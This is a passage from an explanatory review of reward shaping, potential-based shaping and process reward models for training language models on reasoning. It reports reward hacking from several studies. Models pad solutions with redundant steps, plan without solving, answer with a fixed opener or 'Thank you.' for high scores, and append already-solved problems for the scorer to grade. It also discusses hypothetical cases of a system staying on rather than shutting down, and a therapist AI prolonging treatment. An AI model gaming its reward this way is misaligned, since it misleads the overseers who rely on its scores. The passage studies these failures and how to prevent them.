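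Longer clips contain some real reward as well as the value of the final state, so the learner recovers a mixture of the two. Marklund and colleagues write that severe misalignment follows with longer clips too, but their third theorem covers only single steps. The theorem also assumes that people choose exactly by the bootstrapped formula, which the driving experiments support only loosely.

### Working as a person would

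Marklund and colleagues consider the reassuring possibility that a learner might do the task as a person would if the proxy rewards the states that people value along the way, because a person who approves of the ladder also climbs it.

Rewarding a means as if it were an end sometimes helps. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, a learner given a bonus of 0.2 per forward step still walks straight to the goal. It may also learn to do so faster, because it earns reward before it first reaches the goal. In Beamrider, another of the Atari games, agents trained on human choices did better than agents trained on choices based on the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues think the people were probably shaping the reward, that is, rewarding progress to speed up learning.

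But a person leaves the ladder because she wants the key. A learner whose reward for being on the ladder is above the tipping point has no such reason to leave, so it stays there, which no person doing the task would do. The three-state example shows that the reassuring view isn't true in general.

A learner that works as a person would can also go wrong, by following the trainer's old route when a better one is available, even if it finishes the task every time. Suppose someone builds a door from s0 straight to the goal, and the trainer gives the usual bonus for the single step through it. The true return is 1 for the door and 0.81, after discounting, for the corridor. With a bonus of 0.2, the proxy return is 1.2 for the door and about 1.35 for the corridor, because the learner collects the bonus three times in the corridor. It therefore ignores the door. Any bonus above about 0.11 has this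 effect, which is well below the 0.27 that would make the learner shuttle. Alice's assistant would be making the same mistake if it kept serving her vegetables after someone had invented the pill.

### Beyond three states

The first theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They name two properties that they expect to make other environments sensitive: the learner can't often visit some states that give a high reward, and some states it can visit often have a high value but a reward well below average.

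Changing any of the example's properties changes the result. If ε is 0.5 instead of 0.01, the learner waits two steps on average instead of 100, and β has to exceed about 0.63 before the learner stays at the means. If both actions lead on to the end, the learner can't stay at the means, and no amount of conflation stops it from reaching the end. The low reward at the means makes the outcome terrible rather than merely wasteful, because a stuck learner loses 1 on every step. If the reward there were 0, it would earn nothing.

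Marklund and colleagues say that the definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect anticipated reward to influence the learned reward heavily. The kind of score the means receives also matters. They note earlier work showing that a proxy equal to the exact advantage, unlike one equal to value, leaves the best policies unchanged.

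Two hypothetical cases suggest how the problem could arise outside games. In the first, a company trains an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, using choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Therapists often treat the disorder by exposing patients to a thought that triggers a compulsion and asking them not to act on it, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. The proxy reward learned from these choices would probably favour the short abstentions, which are a means to recovery. Because a cured patient no longer needs the therapist and generates no more proxy reward, the highest-scoring policy might be to keep asking for one-minute abstentions for ever.

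Nobody has built this therapist. Building one would require a learner that maximises reward over a whole course of treatment, not one response at a time. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-intentioned company would notice the behaviour and fix it. They worry that the company would then have to keep finding and fixing other rewarded means, one after another.

In Marklund and colleagues' other case, a person wants a system to shut down, as an end in itself, and the proxy gives some reward for steps towards shutdown. Shutdown happens once, but the system might be able to repeat the steps, so it could earn more by staying on and taking them indefinitely. This differs from the usual argument, which is that AI systems may resist shutdown because they have to keep running to achieve almost any goal.

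When the proxy rewards the steps towards shutdown, the system stays on to keep collecting that reward. Staying on is still a means, so describing the system as one that treats self-preservation as an end in itself doesn't quite fit the example. The example also requires that the system can undo or repeat the steps without shutting down. If it could close each of its programs only once, it would run out of steps to take.

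## Potential-based shaping: rewarding steps without changing the goal

A learner can collect a bonus for forward steps repeatedly if stepping back carries no penalty. The obvious fix is to penalize each step back by roughly the bonus given for the step forward. In 1999, Ng and colleagues worked out how to set these penalties so that the extra reward never changes which policy is best.

Their method gives every state a score, the potential, written Φ. A step from state s to state s′ earns its ordinary reward plus

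F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The learner gains the discounted potential of the state it reaches and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Researchers call this potential-based shaping.

### Why the extra reward cancels

Take any path through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The discounted extra reward along it is

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

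The γΦ(x₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(x₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps only γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀) is left. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(x_T) goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(x₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly best one stays nearly best.

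In the corridor, suppose the potential of each square is its value: 0.81 for s0, 0.9 for s1, 1 for s2 and 0 for the goal, because nothing comes after it. Stepping forward from s1 earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Stepping back from s2 earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. A learner that shuttles between the two squares loses 0.19 on each round trip, and no other loop produces a net gain either.

The potentials don't have to be accurate, or even positive. If the three squares instead have potentials of −3, −2 and −1, and the goal has 0, staying at s2 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 per step, even though the agent makes no progress. Staying there forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 in shaping reward, but entering the goal at once also earns a shaping reward of 1. Entering the goal is still better because it also earns the true reward of 1. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward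 Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* corrects the common statement that a loop earns no shaping reward. A loop can earn some, but never enough to make looping a better choice than it was under the original reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward for steps is guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the trainer assumes nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment, as the bonus of 0.2 per forward step was in the corridor until someone built the door.

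Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared potential-based shaping with a one-sided bonus based on the same distances. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the only gap in a wall or, in a second task, in a strip of lava. The potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. The one-sided bonus rewarded the agent whenever the potential rose but did not penalise it when the potential fell. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every test. With potential-based shaping, the success rate averaged over training was about 90% with the wall and 45% with the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned about 2.0 in one-sided bonuses, comparable to the return for reaching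 the goal.

### A potential as a belief

Many learners keep updating estimates of the return they can expect from each action in each state. These estimates, called Q-values, often start at 0. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first appeared in 2003) compares two such learners. One starts with any set of Q-values and receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping, but starts with the same Q-values with the state's potential added to each.

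After each step, a learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of an error: the reward it received, plus γ times its best estimate for the next state, minus its old estimate. For the shaped learner the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

For the other learner it is

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These expressions are the same, so both learners make the same corrections when given the same experience. Their estimates for every action in a state s therefore always differ by Φ(s), and because this difference doesn't depend on the action, both learners rank the actions identically.

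Shaping therefore works like a starting belief about which states have good prospects, and experience can correct that belief. A reward of 0.5 for standing on s2 is different, because the learner receives it on every visit, so experience confirms it.

The difference matters in practice if someone builds the door from s0 to the goal after the trainer has set the potentials at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The potential of s0 is then too low, since its true value has risen to 1. Under shaping, the walk through the corridor has a return of 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 and the door has a return of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the learner takes the door even though its trainer knew nothing about it. Similarly, an assistant that treated Alice's vegetables as a promising route to health could drop them once a pill worked better.

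Wiewiora's proof covers learners that keep a separate estimate for every state and action and choose actions by the differences between estimates. The *Unified Framework* review warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks. Wiewiora also notes that a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) similarly warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, although the best policy stays the same.

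### Advantage mistaken for reward

When the potential of each state is its true value, the shaped reward becomes r + γV(s′) − V(s). This equals the action's advantage, or averages to it if the result involves chance. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the learner can act well by looking only one step ahead. Ng and colleagues noted that this makes learning easy, and suggested using approximations of the value as potentials.

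It also means that a learner can mistake advantage for reward without changing its goal, but mistaking value for reward can be disastrous. The table gives the discounted totals for a learner that starts at s2.

| What each step pays | Enter the goal | Stay at s2 for ever | Shuttle between s2 and s1 for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward plus the value of the square reached | 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
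| Advantage | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The second and third rows use the same values for the squares. Advantage also subtracts the value of the square the learner leaves, so the learner can't collect that value again by staying put or coming back.

Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as reward preserves the set of best policies. No policy can get a total reward above 0, and a policy gets 0 only if it takes a best action every time. But a learner that estimates the advantage from people's choices has only an approximation. Choices between clips of equal length can't show whether every step's score is too high by the same constant, because the constant cancels when the learner compares the clips' total scores.

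In the corridor, suppose every learned advantage is 0.2 too high. Entering the goal from s2 then earns 0.2, while staying at s2 earns 0.1 per step, or 1 in total, so the learner never finishes. Any constant overestimate above about 0.11 has this effect. If the advantages are too low, every extra step reduces the total reward, and a learner may rush to end a task that it ought to continue.

Knox and colleagues looked for this failure in 90 small grid worlds. A program used the regret formula to choose between clips, and the researchers varied the number of choices (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips (one or two steps) and whether the choices contained random errors. In each of the 1,080 resulting runs, they compared a learner that took the highest-scoring action with one that treated the scores as rewards and planned to collect as much reward as possible.

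The two learners performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the highest total score of any loop predicted which learner would do better. If that total was positive, the learner that treated scores as rewards repeated the loop for ever, and if it was negative, that learner ended the task. Which behaviour was better depended on whether the task was worth finishing. In the other two runs, both learners did nearly as well as possible.

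The error was therefore harmless in most of these small worlds. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why methods that assume partial return often work well even though people don't choose that way. In another 100 grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward, which is consistent with the estimates acting as good shaping.

Their fix is to extend the clips past the end of the task with steps in which the learner stays in the final state and earns nothing. Comparisons with these steps give the scores a fixed reference point. In 30 grid worlds, the best score in each state moved closer to 0, and learners that treated the scores as rewards generally did better. The scores didn't reach exactly 0, though, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards finishing or not finishing often remains.

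They also tried subtracting the best score in each state from all the scores there, which removed the difference between the two learners in all 90 worlds. They advise against this in practice because, if people had chosen by partial return, the scores would be real rewards and the subtraction could change which policy is best.

### Are people's approvals differences in potential?

If people praised every advance and took back the right amount of praise for every retreat, a learner could safely add up their approvals without correction. The dog-training experiments suggest that people don't do this, since feedback around the six-step garden loop averaged +1.20 instead of 0.

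With discounting, negative potentials can give a loop a positive total. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the potentials around this loop would have to average about −20. The step into the house, which ends the task, would then need a score of around 20, and the slider only went up to 1. More likely, people punished retreat too little.

People also changed their response to the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before, which a changing potential could explain but a fixed one can't. The *Unified Framework* review describes a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to potentials that change during training. The learner must value the state it leaves using the potential at the time it leaves, and the state it reaches using the potential at the time it arrives. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on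 this result to keep improving a potential throughout training, and *PGPO* (2026) uses potential differences to give credit to individual steps of multi-turn agents.

Raw approvals don't have the form that potential-based shaping requires, but a trainer can convert them. Suppose a dog trainer praises every step onto a path tile with +0.5, and the learner treats this as the tile's potential instead of as a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step from one path tile to another then gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the learner no longer gains by pacing up and down.

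But this conversion works only if the trainer already knows which approvals concern means. Suppose the dog's owner punishes steps into the garden because she minds trampled flowers for their own sake. Giving garden tiles a potential of −0.5 would subtract 0.95 from the dog's reward when it steps off the path and add 0.95 when it steps back on. Over the whole walk, her dislike would have no effect on which route was best, because shaping cancels whatever the trainer puts into the potential, whether it concerns a means or an end.

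The dog would also need a separate reward for reaching the house, because the theorem applies only to a goal already in the reward. Many systems trained on human feedback have no such reward because their learned reward replaces the task's own, so there may be no original best policy to preserve.

### Turning advice into potentials

People often approve of actions, but a potential defined only on states can't express a preference between two actions that lead to the same state. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* therefore extended potentials to pairs of states and actions. Because the potential can then differ between actions in the same state, a learner may have to add it back to its value estimates before choosing an action.

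Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, went further and proposed a way to convert any advice at all. While the learner works on the task, it also learns a potential by treating the advice, with its sign reversed, as a second reward. Writing A for the advice and a′ for the next action, this potential eventually satisfies, on average,

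Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The shaping reward then equals the trainer's advice, and the method appeared to deliver it without changing the best policy. A demonstration by Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, let people advise a Mario-playing agent through potential-based shaping while it learned.

The promise looks too good, because a reward for riding towards the goal is also advice, and adding it directly sent the simulated bicycle round in circles. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in the 2015 proof. The terms of the sum cancel except for −Φ(s, a), where a is the action the learner is about to take and Φ is the potential at that moment. The 2015 proof used the initial potential instead, which the method sets to 0,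 so there seemed to be nothing to add back. That is correct only for the first step of training.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw by testing the 2015 method in a two-by-two grid, with an "expert" that rewarded moves away from the goal. The method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. A corrected version, which adds the current potential back before each choice, did find it.

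When the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the learner with the correction was slower than one with no advice. Positive advice drives the potential of an action further and further below 0. The potential that the learner adds back is therefore lower than the earlier ones it used for shaping, which discourages the actions the expert recommended.

Behboudian and colleagues propose leaving the reward unchanged. Their learner keeps separate estimates for the task and the advice, and gradually reduces the advice's influence on its choices to nothing. It recovered from bad advice in the small grid, and good advice helped it learn faster in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. But in the small grid the researchers faded out bad advice over about 5 episodes and good advice over about 50, and a trainer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the speed as well.

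### How episodes end

In a task that ends, the potential of the final state does not cancel out. Suppose the corridor has a trapdoor behind s0 that ends the task and gives no reward, and the trainer assigns it a potential of 10. Stepping into it then produces a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.81 = 8.19, far more than the learner can get by walking to the goal.

If the task continued after the fall, the learner would lose this gain. It would receive a reward of −1 for each step it remained in a state with a potential of 10, and the discounted total of −9 would cancel the 9 it gained on entry. Ending the task avoids these penalties, so the learner keeps the 9. The usual rule, which the *Unified Framework* review credits to Grześ (2017), is to give every final state, including the bad ones, a potential of 0.

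In the lava task, that rule had the side effect of rewarding the agent for stepping into lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, so dying raised the potential to 0. Halfway to the goal, this gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. Dying is never the best policy, because the discounted shaping reward for the whole episode is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. But an untrained agent hasn't learned this. With the wider of two fields of view, 53% of early training episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

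The problem shrank when the researchers based the potential on distance along the shortest safe route instead of straight-line distance. Early deaths fell to 29%, and the agents learned faster than without shaping. But in the task with the wall and a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 agents trained with this potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while every unshaped agent learned. The researchers tested whether the negative potentials caused the loops by giving the agent a small reward for each extra step, but shifting the potentials to remove that reward didn't stop the loops.

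### A running robot

Jeon, Heim and colleagues tried shaping on a much harder task in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds, with additional rewards for staying upright, keeping its body at a height of 0.60 metres and holding its legs in a regular posture. One group of robots received these additional rewards directly at every moment, another received them as potentials, and a third received none of them.

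Over ten runs per group, the potentials only slightly improved learning speed and final performance on the main rewards. Their larger benefit was that the engineers didn't have to tune the rewards as carefully. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each posture reward from a tenth to ten times its normal setting, the robots with potentials performed much more consistently. With large direct rewards, the robots sacrificed good running to improve their posture. A strong reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

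At the normal settings, the robots with direct rewards held their bodies at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly what the engineers had asked for. Those with potentials held theirs at 0.639 metres and scored better on the main rewards. Both groups avoided the inward-turned legs that the unshaped robots developed, so the potentials still guided learning but held the robots less tightly to the suggested posture.

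Jeon and colleagues had to give up the exact guarantee to get these results. Discounting inside the shaping formula made learning unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the learner still discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99. This difference equals the correct shaping reward plus 0.01 × Φ(s′). The robot therefore still received a reward for good posture as an end in itself, one hundredth the size of a direct reward with the same weight.

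## Process supervision: scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

A language model solving a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning in steps before answering. Outcome supervision trains the model on judgements of the final answer only. Process supervision trains it on judgements of each step, usually from a process reward model, a neural network trained to score solution steps. People want most of these steps only because they lead to the answer, so a trainer who rewards them risks the same mistake as one who rewards climbing the ladder.

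Unlike in the corridor, a model writing a solution can't return to an earlier state and collect its reward again. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), each new state is the earlier text with the next piece added. But the model can write another step much like the last one, and if that step also earns a positive score, padding the solution increases the total reward, just as walking round a loop does.

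### Three measures of the same step

Let pₜ be the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it carries on after step t, and let p₀ be that probability when it has only read the question. A score for step t could measure any of the following:

- Correctness: 1 if the step contains no mistake, otherwise 0.
- Value: pₜ.
- Advantage: pₜ − pₜ₋₁.

The true reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, and Yang and colleagues note that nearly all training of language models leaves later rewards undiscounted. Value, the expected return, is then the probability of success. A step has only one possible result, the existing text with the step added, so its advantage over the model's current policy is the change in that probability.

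Suppose a model is asked to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99 and starts with a 50% chance of getting it right. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Step | Correctness | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pair the first number with the last: 1 + 99 = 100, 3 + 97 = 100, and so on. | 1 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| 2. So every pair adds up to 100. | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3. There are 50 odd numbers, which make 25 pairs. | 1 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
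| 4. The total is 25 × 100 = 2,500. | 1 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Step 2 only restates step 1. It is true, so it gets full marks for correctness. The model still has an 80% chance of success, so the step scores 0.80 for value and, because that chance hasn't changed, 0 for advantage. If the model had written in step 3 that there are 50 pairs, that step would score 0 for correctness. Its value might be 0.25, since the model sometimes corrects such an error, and its advantage would then be −0.55.

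The choice matters once a learner adds up the scores. The next table shows what happens if the model writes step 2 ten more times before going on, assuming the repetition doesn't affect its chance of success.

| What the learner is paid | Four steps | Fourteen steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of correctness scores | 4 | 14 |
| Sum of values | 3.55 | 11.55 |
| Sum of advantages | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest correctness score | 1 | 1 |

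The advantages add up to the final probability minus the starting one, because the intermediate probabilities cancel. Taking the lowest score also makes padding pointless, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

### Where step labels come from

Early work relied on people to judge correctness. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome supervision on school-level word problems, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a collection of human judgements of solution steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, point out that PRM800K's 800,000 labels cover only about 12,000 problems. Human labelling was expensive, so researchers looked for ways to label steps automatically.

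Math-Shepherd, a method from Wang and colleagues, labels each reasoning step using rollouts, which are continuations sampled from a model. If the model continues eight times from step 2 and reaches the right answer six times, the step's estimated value is 0.75. These labels measure value, although researchers often use them as if they measured correctness. A false step can get a good label because the model tends to recover from it, and a true step at the start of a hard problem can get a bad one. According to Yang and colleagues, later work found that rollout labels are often worse than human ones.

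The methods compared in *SAGE* (2026) include a version that needs less computation. It labels every opening stretch of a successful solution as positive and every opening stretch of a failed one as negative, which amounts to estimating value from a single rollout.

Setlur and colleagues, in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for scoring a step's advantage instead, which is how much the step changes the chance of a right answer. They measure this by having a second model finish the solution from before and after the step. A restatement like step 2 would get no credit.

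Labels meant to measure a step's correctness can also end up partly measuring its value. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to label steps as correct or incorrect. When it could see the right answer, it tended to mark flawed steps correct if the solution ended well and sound steps incorrect if it ended badly. In another version, the model checked each step 16 times without seeing the answer, and the majority verdict became the label. A process reward model trained on these labels was slightly better at finding the first error in a solution than one trained on the labels made with the answer visible, scoring 67.5 out of 100 against 66.4.

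### Planning without solving

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and used its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematical model, on about 8,000 problems. When they added up the step scores in the ordinary way, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged around 30% on five sets of competition-level problems, down from 39.5% before this training. Also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

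One solution they analyse has three steps of planning followed by six steps of working, some of them wrong. The process reward model reasonably gave the planning high scores and the wrong steps negative ones. But adding up these scores made planning more likely and working less likely, until the model learned to plan and then stop. This clearly treats a means as an end, because a plan is useful only if a solution follows, and the model was rewarded for planning whether or not one did.

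Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and the steps after it get 0. To do this without rewriting their training code, they multiplied each score r by a weight,

exp(−r/T) / Σ exp(−r/T)

where the sum runs over all the steps in the solution and T is a small number, 0.1 in their experiments. The lowest score gets nearly all the weight, so adding up the weighted scores gives roughly the minimum.

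With this change, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many updates. The two methods performed about equally well in the end. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for step scores and 48.3% for final answers, but averaging their scores on the five problem sets gives 48.3% for both.

These results come from the best saved version of each model. After about 270 updates, the model trained only on step scores began to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without access to what comes next, so it rated these replies highly even though no solution followed. This is largely scorer error, because such replies are not steps towards any answer.

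Checking final answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems, while taking the minimum of the step scores, prevented this failure and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the five problem sets, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, so the stability is probably a more dependable result than the higher average.

### Too many steps, or only one

Rahman and colleagues tried several ways of turning step judgements into rewards. Their process reward model explains its judgement of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One reward combined the two:

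0.4 × (k/n) + 0.6 × y

where k of the n steps are correct and y is 1 if the model approves the whole solution and 0 otherwise. The learner responded by splitting simple operations into many tiny steps. If one step in four is wrong, k/n is 0.75. Splitting the three correct steps into 19 raises it to 0.95 and adds 0.08 to the reward, while the solution is just as wrong as before. Insofar as the tiny steps really were correct, the learner was treating a means as an end. Of the four formulas that Rahman and colleagues tested, this one gave the lowest accuracy.

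Another formula had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step a reward of 1/n, so that a long solution couldn't earn more in total than a short one, and then compared each step's reward with the average over all steps in a group of solutions. Suppose one correct solution has a single step, worth 1, and another has four, worth 0.25 each. The average over the five steps is 0.4, so the single step is 0.6 above average, while each of the other four is 0.15 below it, for a total of −0.6. The formula therefore rewards one correct solution and punishes the other. Without a further penalty, the learner put whole solutions into one step. This resulted from the formula's arithmetic, not from the learner's attachment to a means, and it can happen even when the scorer makes no mistakes.

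A third exploit did depend on scorer error. The learner would append an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the process reward model would grade that one instead. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by imposing rules on the format.

The simplest reward formula used the verdict on the whole solution and ignored the judgements of individual steps. A learner trained this way reached 41.1% on three sets of problems, compared with 38% for one rewarded for matching the known answers. When the scorer gave a verdict without examining the steps, the learner reached only 33.5%. Checking steps can therefore help in grading a whole solution, even if the learner is never rewarded for individual steps. A variant that withheld credit from steps whose judgement disagreed with the solution's overall standing reached 44%, though it also needed a penalty to discourage padding.

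Padding also appears outside mathematics. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions about a passage of text. They scored each sentence of reasoning +1 if the passage supported it and −1 if it didn't. This was another case of rewarding a means whether or not it helped, and the models began to write sentences that were correct but added no information.

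To stop this, Nie and colleagues compared each sentence with the most similar one before it. The first close repeat of a sentence lost 0.2 of its reward, the second lost 0.4, and so on until the fifth lost all of it. Removing this penalty lowered one model's accuracy only from 62.3% to 61.1%, perhaps because a separate penalty on repeated phrases was still in place. Removing the phrase penalty instead lowered accuracy to 54.7%.

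If the final answer is wrong, their method also withholds the step rewards and lowers the score of the entire chain of reasoning. A model trained this way can't earn reward by planning without solving the problem. It could still earn extra reward by adding unnecessary steps on the way to a right answer, so the penalties are also needed.

### Near-perfect scores for wrong answers

Padding can't explain every failure. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, using two open process reward models. The first, from Skywork, estimates the probability of success after each step, and they used its score for the last step as the reward. The second, from the Qwen family, looks for the first error, and they used its lowest step score. Neither reward adds up scores over steps.

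With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got above about 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then had the trained model solve problems from the 2025 competition and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from style.

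The other 57% remained after the rewording, but presumably little of it reflected better reasoning either. A score meant to be the probability of success shouldn't exceed 0.8 when the model is nearly always wrong. This scorer error would be just as misleading to a learner whose only goal was a correct final answer.

Ordinary tests hadn't revealed how exploitable style was. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded existing solutions, the score from a larger version of the Skywork scorer changed by only 0.02 on average. The scorer's size may explain part of the difference, but training also searches for weaknesses that a fixed set of examples may miss.

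The Qwen scorer failed differently. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error, so its high score was correct by the standard used. But people want error-free steps as a means to a correct answer, and here they were rewarded as an end. This happened even though the reward was the minimum of the step scores, which keeps the model from raising its reward by padding but gives it no incentive to finish the problem.

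The same Qwen scorer had resisted a more direct attack. When Tiwari and colleagues added up to 100 specially chosen tokens to flawed solutions, the small Skywork scorer's average rating rose from 0.24 to 0.95, while the Qwen scorer's fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The Qwen scorer's resistance to this tampering evidently did not protect it against a model that stopped writing solutions.

The trained model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were hard, so its accuracy might have stayed low under any reward. The more important finding is how far the reward could rise while accuracy stayed low.

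### Does the shaping guarantee carry over?

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) presents process reward models as principled, arguing that the shaping theorem protects the best policy, and suggests the share of valid steps as the potential. The theorem applies to process rewards only if the scores enter the reward as differences in potential. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the usual conditions, a matching discount factor and a final potential of 0, to systems that act over several turns. A plain sum, average or minimum of step scores doesn't meet these conditions.

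Roitman's potential shows why the final value matters. Without discounting, the differences in potential add up to k/n, the share of valid steps in the finished solution, minus the starting potential. If the potential then drops to 0, the learner loses k/n and the best policy stays the same. Otherwise, the learner keeps k/n, which Rahman and colleagues' learner increased by splitting its steps.

Skywork's estimates of success have the same weakness. The differences between successive scores add up to the last score minus a constant, so a learner rewarded with these differences would have the same incentive as the learner Tiwari and colleagues trained on the last score alone. If the scorer also judges the ending, its errors there count in full. To prevent this, the trainer has to set the last score to 0 and reward a checked answer separately.

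Exact advantages pass the test without this correction, because the true probability of success is either 1 or 0 once the model has given its answer. Advantages estimated by a process reward model are safe only to the extent that its last estimate matches the real result.

The guarantee also limits how much shaping can achieve. Under correct shaping without discounting, the extra rewards for a whole solution add up to the negative of the question's potential, which is the same for every solution to that question. GRPO, the training method used by Tiwari, Rahman and many others, compares the rewards of several solutions to the same question, so this constant cancels out. If a trainer combines the shaping rewards into one total per solution, they therefore have no effect. They can speed up learning only if the training method credits each step separately.

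Many step rewards are not designed to meet the conditions. The process-reward baseline in *SAGE* adds the average step score to the reward for the final answer, which is not a difference in potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* makes the same point about Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model supplies a general reward function. Bad output from the language model can change which policy is best, so the paper recommends that designers either use potentials or explain why they need something else.

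### Rewards for an agent's turns

Research published in 2026 still mostly bases the main reward on the final result. Yang and colleagues say that models usually get no reward for intermediate steps and a single reward at the end, which comes from checking the answer or from a learned reward model. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model popularised training on checkable answers, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process reward scores as the primary reward, because the model being trained can exploit quirks of the scorer. Companies may train their strongest models using methods they don't publish, so the research literature is only a partial guide to how those models are trained.

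Rewards that arrive only at the end are a bigger problem for agents, which may call tools and read the results over many turns before anyone can judge their work. Some recent methods therefore reward individual turns, and several use potentials. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, probes the agent at two points, scores each probe as if it were the final outcome, and rewards the difference between the two scores. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) builds a function that estimates how far a task has advanced and rewards changes in that estimate, in addition to rewarding success.

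The guarantee is weaker in practice than these formulas imply. The TACO paper acknowledges that its training method rescales rewards across groups of attempts and that its probes only approximate the value of a state. It therefore uses the theorem to argue for the form of the reward and doesn't claim that the whole procedure preserves the best policy.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software that surrounds a language model and directs its work. It proves that adding potential-based rewards would not change which controller is best, but sets every potential to 0 in its experiments, so the reward depends only on the quality of the finished task. This avoids rewarding means as if they were ends, but gives up any help that turn-level rewards could have provided.

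### When people want the reasoning itself

So far this section has treated reasoning steps as means to an answer, but some people also want the reasoning itself to be sound. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), the research organisation Ought argued for building AI systems out of reasoning steps that people can understand and check. One reason was that nobody can check the outcome of a long-range forecast or a policy decision in time to train on it. Another was that a system optimised for measured outcomes may learn to game the measurement.

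Someone who wants sound reasoning for its own sake has good reason to object to a false step even if the answer is right. That objection, like the dog owner's dislike of trampled flowers, belongs in the reward and not in a potential.

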